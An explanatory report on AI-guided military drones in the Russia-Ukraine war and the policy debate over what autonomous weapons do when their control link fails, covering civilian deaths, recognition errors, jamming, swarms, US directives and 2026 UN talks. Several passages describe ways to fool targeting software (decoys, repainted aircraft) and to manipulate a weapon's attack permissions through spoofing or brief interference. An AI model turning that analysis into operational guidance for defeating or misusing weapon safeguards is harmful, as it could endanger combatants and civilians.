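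The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded before it reached the tanks, so the deaths were apparently not a case of mistaken identity. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building or noticed the people, though a person had already decided to attack a gas station in a city. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

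Ukraine is also testing AI that selects targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August there were no reports of deaths from these tests. Any deaths might go unreported because, as Small Wars Journal points out, an attack without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and the Russians had not encrypted the data. Ukrainian makers already encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, according to CSIS, and this would also make an attack harder to investigate.

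### What the software gets wrong

Recognition software can miss a real target, attack the wrong object, or lock on correctly and then lose track. The Lancet that hit the debris had lost track of its target. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect Russian tanks in battlefield tests, even though developers had trained the software on footage of tanks in fields.

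Targeting software that fails to recognize a target usually just wastes a drone, but software that picks the wrong target can send the drone into a decoy or a friendly or civilian vehicle. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable tanks and false artillery. A CSIS paper describes AI as an answer to decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in 2025, Russia changed the paint on its aircraft and put tires on them. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that these changes might confuse software that identifies planes by matching them to stored images.

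Bad weather and darkness can hide targets from a drone's camera, just as they hide landmarks, and dense cities make targets hard to identify for both software and trained operators. Distance makes all of these problems worse, because a vehicle that takes up only a few pixels in the image gives the software little detail to analyze. A better camera costs more, which matters for a weapon that is used only once.

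Civilian vehicles are a harder problem, and better cameras won't solve it, because soldiers on both sides drive ordinary cars, vans and pickups. One Ukrainian system that CSIS describes can recognize civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. The software may correctly identify a van, but that doesn't show whether the van is carrying ammunition or a family. A pilot may not know either, but can watch where the van comes from and who gets in.

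The 80 percent identification figure doesn't show how often the software mistakes something harmless for a target. Suppose it recognizes 80 percent of military vehicles and wrongly labels 5 percent of civilian ones as military. Among 90 military and 10 civilian vehicles near the front, it would flag an average of 72 military vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones. On a road farther back with 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles, it would flag an average of 8 military vehicles and 4.5 civilian ones, so more than a third of its targets would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but the same effect made false alarms so common for Patriot crews in 2003. It suggests that results from the front line can't be applied to attacks on supply roads, where Ukraine now uses longer-range drones with AI.

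### Is jamming obsolete?

Axe argues that AI terminal guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem that made Jajcay's drones unreliable. This is mostly right for a drone that has already locked on, because a jammer has no commands left to block. A drone without an antenna is even harder to stop. It has no control link at any stage, and it doesn't transmit, so detectors that rely on radio signals may give no warning, as Zakharchenko notes.

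Defenders can still shoot these drones down. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones downed some near Zaporizhzhia in late June. Its sources are police and military units that took part, and it doesn't say how many drones got through.

Most of the tasks surrounding an attack still need a link, starting with finding the target. If the video fails 3 km from the target, the pilot has nothing to lock on to. A drone without an antenna avoids this problem only if the target does not move. A 30 km flight at 100 km/h takes 18 minutes. In that time a truck moving at 10 m/s can travel almost 11 km, and nobody can tell the drone where it has gone. Such drones are therefore best suited to fixed objects, like a gas station, or to roads where some target is likely to pass.

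Even long-range attacks on fixed targets have depended on human operators. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful strikes on Russian oil refineries in the period CSIS studied. It flew parts of the route by itself, but an operator mostly handled the final approach, in at least one case from more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not discuss how the operators stayed in contact with the drones.

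The pilot also needs the link to confirm what the target is and, after lock-on, to call off the attack. Locking on from farther away gives better protection against jamming but leaves more time in which nobody may be able to intervene. At 60 km/h, a drone that locks on from 500 meters guides itself for 30 seconds, while one that locks on from 2 km does so for two minutes. In two minutes, a car traveling at 50 km/h covers 1.7 km, far enough to leave an empty road and enter a village. Jamming the link during that time doesn't stop the drone, but it can prevent the pilot from calling off the attack.

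Jamming a reconnaissance drone's video after a strike can lead the attacker to send a second drone or to leave a damaged target in use, even if the jamming did not stop the first strike.

Software updates require footage from earlier flights, though they don't require a link during the flight. A drone that transmits nothing and destroys itself leaves its makers no record of what it saw, so they may not find out why it missed. They have to get footage from other drones, most of which have a link or return.

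Jamming has therefore lost much of its value as a last defense around a vehicle or trench. Farther out, it can still stop a pilot from finding a target, but it has to cover a much larger area. It also still works on the many drones without onboard guidance. Attackers can't easily tell in advance which jammers they will meet, or defenders whether the drones will have onboard guidance, so both have reason to keep paying for the older methods.

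### Groups of drones

Onboard targeting removes the need for a link to the pilot, but drones that work as a team need links to one another. In a swarm, as developers use the word, the drones share what they see and divide the targets among themselves. The number of possible pairs among $n$ drones is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten drones have 45 possible pairs and 100 drones have 4,950, so ten times as many drones have 110 times as many pairs.

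Designers can coordinate a swarm without linking every pair of drones. If one drone directs the other 99, the swarm needs only 99 links, but it loses coordination if someone shoots down the leader. If each drone exchanges data with its four nearest neighbors, 100 drones need about 200 links. Messages then have to pass through several drones, and interference in the middle of the swarm can split it into groups that no longer share information.

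Links between neighboring drones are harder to jam because they are short. If two drones are 200 meters apart and an equally powerful jammer is 2 km away, each drone receives its neighbor's signal 100 times more strongly than the jammer's. The advantage shrinks as the swarm approaches the jammer, which may also be far more powerful than a small drone's transmitter.

Drones can also fly as a group without any links, but several may then attack the same target. If six drones each pick one of six targets at random, they will hit only about four different ones on average, even if none misses. Real drones would probably do worse, because similar software tends to select the same conspicuous object.

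CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in Ukraine around the end of 2024. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed six Russian drones flying together with wings painted in different colors, apparently so they could recognize each other by camera. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones of this type a day, in test groups of two to six. The drones reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. If those reports are right, drones were choosing their own targets more than a year before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, and on a larger scale than most accounts of the period suggest.

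The Zaporizhzhia drones also flew in a group of about six, but they transmitted no radio signals. They may have coordinated by camera, or each may have followed its own program. The ten drones in Kokhanovskyy's account could likewise have been a swarm or ten separate weapons released at the same time.

Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* makes the boldest claim, citing an April 2026 CSIS report that Russia's V2U can coordinate across dozens of drones. It also describes Russian swarms and Ukrainian interceptors adapting to each other while people only observe, but it names no battle in which this happened. Many interceptor crews still rely on radar operators to direct them and on a pilot to make the final approach. The largest groups in the detailed reports from the front have about six drones.

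## Human control when the link is lost

Operators need a working link to supervise or recall a weapon. A drone built without a control link gives opponents no such link to jam, but nobody can recall it. Opponents attack links most heavily around whatever they most want to protect, which is also where decoys and false positions are most likely. A weapon that switches to acting alone when its link fails will therefore do so mainly in those places, and after its operator has stopped receiving pictures. Its designers and commanders have to decide in advance what it will do in that situation.

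### Abort, hold or continue

A weapon programmed to abort breaks off its attack when the link fails, then returns home, lands or disarms itself. This protects anyone it might have hit by mistake. It also puts the attacking side at a disadvantage, because a jammer that breaks the link for a moment can save the weapon's target, and soldiers counting on the strike may not get another in time. An opponent who knows about the rule also has more reason to buy jammers.

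A weapon set to hold stays in the area and keeps watching, but doesn't attack until its operator regains contact. Holding suits a weapon like the Harpy better than an FPV drone with a few minutes of battery left. If the jammer is still on when the fuel runs low, the weapon has to abort or attack without contact. If the link returns, the scene may have changed since the operator's last approval.

A weapon that continues goes on with its attack, or its search for targets, within limits that a commander approved before launch. Jamming the control link doesn't defeat this design, but the risk shifts to people who enter the area after the commander last checked it. Suppose the commander has confirmed that a stretch of road is free of civilian vehicles, and that one turns onto it every ten minutes on average. If they arrive at random, the chance that none has arrived after $t$ minutes is

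$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-t/10}$$

That is 82 percent after two minutes, 61 percent after five and 5 percent after thirty. The traffic figure is invented, but it illustrates why a time limit that is safe in an empty desert can be far too long on a supply road.

Designers can also combine the three responses. A weapon might hold for two minutes and then abort, or continue only against a target that a person has already marked, as most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance do.

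### How little a weak link can carry

A link under attack may slow down before it fails. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, prepared for this in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program, which developed software to let a group of uncrewed aircraft work together under one person's supervision. The program planned for a link to the commander that carried just 50 kilobits per second.

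| What the aircraft sends | Size | Time to send at 50 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A short text report of a target | 2,000 bits | 0.04 seconds |
| One image | 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits | 16 seconds |
| One second of video | 5 million bits | 100 seconds |

Live video at that quality would need 100 times the link's capacity, so the commander can't watch an attack as it happens. At best, a new still image arrives every 16 seconds. If ten aircraft share the link equally, each can send an image every 160 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 100 km/h covers more than 4 km between images.

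Even a single image may arrive too late for a supervisor to stop an attack. A drone flying at 60 km/h hits a target 500 meters away after 30 seconds. If it sends an image at the start, the image takes 16 seconds to arrive and the supervisor studies it for ten seconds, four seconds are left for a command to stop. At 100 km/h, the drone hits after 18 seconds, while the supervisor is still studying the image.

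CODE's aircraft were therefore meant to analyze their own sensor data and send the commander short recommendations to approve or reject. A weak link can easily carry such messages, but they give the commander no image to check.

Lost messages are most dangerous when a weapon is set to attack unless an operator stops it. If each stop command has an independent 50% chance of getting through and the operator has time to send three, all three will fail one time in eight, however alert the operator is.

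### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 does not require a weapon to keep a working link, and a commander can exercise the required human judgment before launch. If a weapon can't keep an engagement within its commanders' limits, it has to get new input from an operator or, without a link, end the engagement. But as the 2023 text reads, a weapon that is still within those limits may continue the engagement without a link.

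Spoofing can defeat this rule. Independent researcher Burak Oktenli points out in a 2026 Modern War Institute article that the directive also requires tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. Lawyers must review weapons that the Pentagon intends to buy or modify. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, credits the revision with adding "bureaucratic machinery" to support the policy's review process.

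The newer DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. According to Oktenli, it requires testers to include electronic attack that adapts to its target and inputs meant to mislead the software. They must also examine how a system behaves when parts of it have failed or are working badly. This matters for lost links because a weapon that behaves well with all its sensors working may behave quite differently with only half of them.

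The White House ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, and that update could require changes to the manual.

### When permission to attack comes back

Oktenli thinks the Pentagon already requires most of the right tests but leaves out recovery, when lost signals return. The software on an autonomous weapon has a set of actions it may take without asking a person, such as navigating, tracking or attacking. In his example, a circling munition loses its link and its satellite position while smoke and decoys confuse its sensors, and the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one good position update arrives, or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores permission at once, even though an opponent may have caused the improvement.

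He proposes that software withdraw permission immediately but restore it only on stronger evidence. That evidence might be good readings that last for some time, confirmation from an independent sensor, or renewed approval from an operator. Similarly, a thermostat switches heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so the heating doesn't keep turning on and off.

Requiring several good readings in a row makes software less likely to restore permission by mistake. Suppose that under jamming one reading in ten looks good by chance. Over 30 readings, software that requires only one good reading has a 96 percent chance of restoring permission, while software that requires five in a row has a chance of less than 1 in 4,000. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. A spoofer can send a steady false signal that looks good for as long as necessary, so waiting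 alone doesn't protect against deception.

Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, position estimate or software version changed before the attack, the permission would lapse. He wants testers to record when permissions disappear and return during a simulated attack, and to check whether short bursts of interference can switch them on and off. He doesn't propose one standard delay, because a short-range defense against a mass attack has to recover faster than a munition circling near civilians.

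If jamming removes a weapon's permission to attack, an opponent can jam continuously and create a safe area. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon attack on poor evidence. Designers should instead decide before the mission what the weapon may still do under interference. It might keep navigating, follow a target or relay data. It might even attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

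He adds that brief interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. A weapon that regains permission to attack too readily would therefore give an opponent an easy way to influence when it attacks.

He concedes part of the objection in his reply, because any target the weapon can't confirm with its own sensors would be safe from it while the jamming lasted. But a jammer that never switches off reveals its position and may disrupt its own side's links, so maintaining the safe area would put the jamming side at risk. The article describes no trial, so it doesn't show how many legitimate attacks the rule would prevent.

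### Autonomy as a military necessity

One careful argument for autonomy compares drones to soldiers. Armies already expect soldiers who lose contact with headquarters to act on the "commander's intent", a statement of the goal and the key tasks. In another Modern War Institute article, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute proposes giving drones a machine-readable version. He writes that today's autonomous systems follow rigid plans and can't change their tasks without a person. With stated priorities, a drone could do something useful after jamming cuts it off.

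The comparison is weaker for attacks than for reconnaissance. Corbett expects key tasks to be the easiest part of an order to translate into software. But a cut-off soldier also relies on things nobody wrote down, and may notice that a village expected to be empty is full of people. Corbett's example is a reconnaissance drone. He treats lethal force without explicit human approval as an open question, and acknowledges that someone else would probably use the coordinates such a drone reports to attack.

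Jamming near the target is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack by itself, but not necessarily a reason to let it choose the target. The argument for letting software choose is strongest where a pilot gets no picture at all, or where too many attackers arrive at once for people to approve each shot.

Some governments also make a humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegation said that these weapons could significantly reduce the harm from their use. The argument has some basis, since software doesn't panic or tire. But the best-documented recent case is evidence against it. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently exploded because it failed to get around a building.

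### Operational risk

Paul Scharre's 2016 paper on operational risk concerns how much damage a weapon could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment people regain control. If $n$ weapons share a fault, each makes wrongful attacks at a rate $r$, and people need a time $t$ to stop them, the number of wrongful attacks is roughly

$$N \approx n\,r\,t$$

Losing the link mainly increases $t$. Suppose an army sends out 40 single-use drones whose software mistakes a common farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. With working links, an operator who sees the first mistaken strike can recall the drones still in the air. Without the links, all 40 could make the same mistake, and the operator might not find out until they had all attacked.

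Every copy of a program has the same flaws, while different people tend to make different mistakes. An opponent who finds one deception that works can therefore use it against the whole fleet. Scharre worries more about the worst case than the average, because software could make fewer mistakes than people overall and still cause a larger disaster.

The argument is weaker for a single one-way drone, which can make only one wrongful attack. It is strongest for weapons that can fire repeatedly or that armies launch in large numbers. It also depends on operators noticing errors. The Patriot crews of 2003 had working controls but trusted a misleading label.

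### Limits in place of live control

When people limit a weapon's targets, area and duration of operation, they exercise their judgment before launch, so jamming the control link can't remove it. At the final session of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that human control should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN transcript.

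The ICRC supports limits too, although it also wants supervision. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank usually remains a military target, but without a link nobody can update the weapon when the bus changes roles.

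Even a strict limit on target types does not ensure that a weapon identifies its targets correctly. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of mobile rocket launchers, which are military by nature. A weapon limited to attacking them must still determine whether the object its sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular object. A commander can do some of this before launch, including deciding which types of target are lawful. Identifying the particular object has to wait until the weapon finds something. If the link is down by then, the object goes unidentified unless the machine identifies it.

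Limits on where and how long a weapon searches can still make mistakes rarer and smaller. A weapon that searches two square kilometers of trenches for ten minutes will encounter fewer civilian vehicles than one that searches a highway all afternoon. Sari's analysis clarifies but does not settle the legal question of how much verification a commander can replace with a narrow enough area.

### A ban where effects are unpredictable

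The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. According to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, this is commonly read as banning an autonomous weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. Unlike supervision, a ban doesn't depend on an operator being in contact at the right moment, and it can stop an unsuitable weapon before anyone fields it.

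SIPRI notes that lawyers disagree on whether a class of targets can count as a "specific military objective". If a weapon is sent after "any tank in this valley", that target might qualify only under the looser interpretation.

Predictability is just as hard to define. Developers can test a weapon against known jammers and decoys, but an opponent will try to create conditions they never tested. The ban would allow hardly any weapon to operate alone on a contested battlefield if it required certainty about what the weapon will hit, but it may exclude very little if good results on a test range are enough. Predictability also depends on the length of time involved, because a commander may be able to predict a weapon's effects over the next five minutes but not over several hours.

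The ICRC wants a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack. Software trained to find people might miss raised hands that a pilot watching video might recognize, and without a link nobody can correct it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

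### Better links instead of more autonomy

Armies can also spend money on the link instead of on autonomy, as both sides in Ukraine have done with fiber-optic cable. The pilot of a drone connected by cable can call off the attack almost until impact, which makes cable a large-scale alternative for short-range attacks.

Links are harder to protect at long range, where they depend on relays and satellites. A better link also doesn't increase the number of pilots, and a human team may still be too slow against dozens of drones arriving together.

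Even if a link works 99 percent of the time, designers have to decide what the weapon does in the remaining one percent. Better links make this decision matter less often, and an abort rule is easier to accept if jamming seldom triggers it.

### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

Governments discuss these positions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On September 4, 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

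The July draft covered limits and testing in more detail. According to the ICRC, it prohibited using a weapon where people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also required target selection to be adequately predictable and reliable, and weapons to be tested in realistic and variable environments. But it dropped an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people.

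The July draft isn't a reliable guide to the final wording. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated September 3, one day before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

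The agreed text's provisions on supervision do not seem to rule out weapons that keep operating without a link. Before adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it reads paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission limits that a person authorized beforehand. Its examples were self-protection and navigation, so it is not entirely clear whether it also meant attacks. Neither the chair's summary nor the ICRC's paper on the draft mentions a duty to ensure that an operator can always deactivate the weapon.

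The report's description of an autonomous weapon could matter more for lost links than its authors' disagreements over control. It covers a system that "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, and the chair said the system's intended purpose and primary function make no difference. A drone that a pilot controls on nearly every flight would therefore qualify if it can choose and attack targets on its own when the link fails, but not if it can only fly home.

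The boundary is less clear when a weapon is part of a network. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari notes that the report covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. In a network, different sensors and computers may contribute to each attack, so the parts that make up the weapon system can change. A broken link could also change them, which would complicate reviewing the system's legality in advance.

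### Two more years of drafting

The treaty's member states met in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and that negotiations should begin. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers these weapons.

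Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a majority could not impose one. Early on November 21, the states agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expects the work to establish which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates.

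The states chose to finish the drafting before deciding whether the result will be legally binding. Switzerland called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision "watered-down".

The campaigners have a point about speed, since both sides in Ukraine changed their drones several times in the two years before the conference. But the compromise kept the United States and Russia in the talks, and a treaty without them would not bind two of the countries most likely to use these weapons. For now, the existing laws of war and national policies such as Directive 3000.09 govern what a weapon may do after losing its link, and a government can rewrite its own policy without other countries' agreement.
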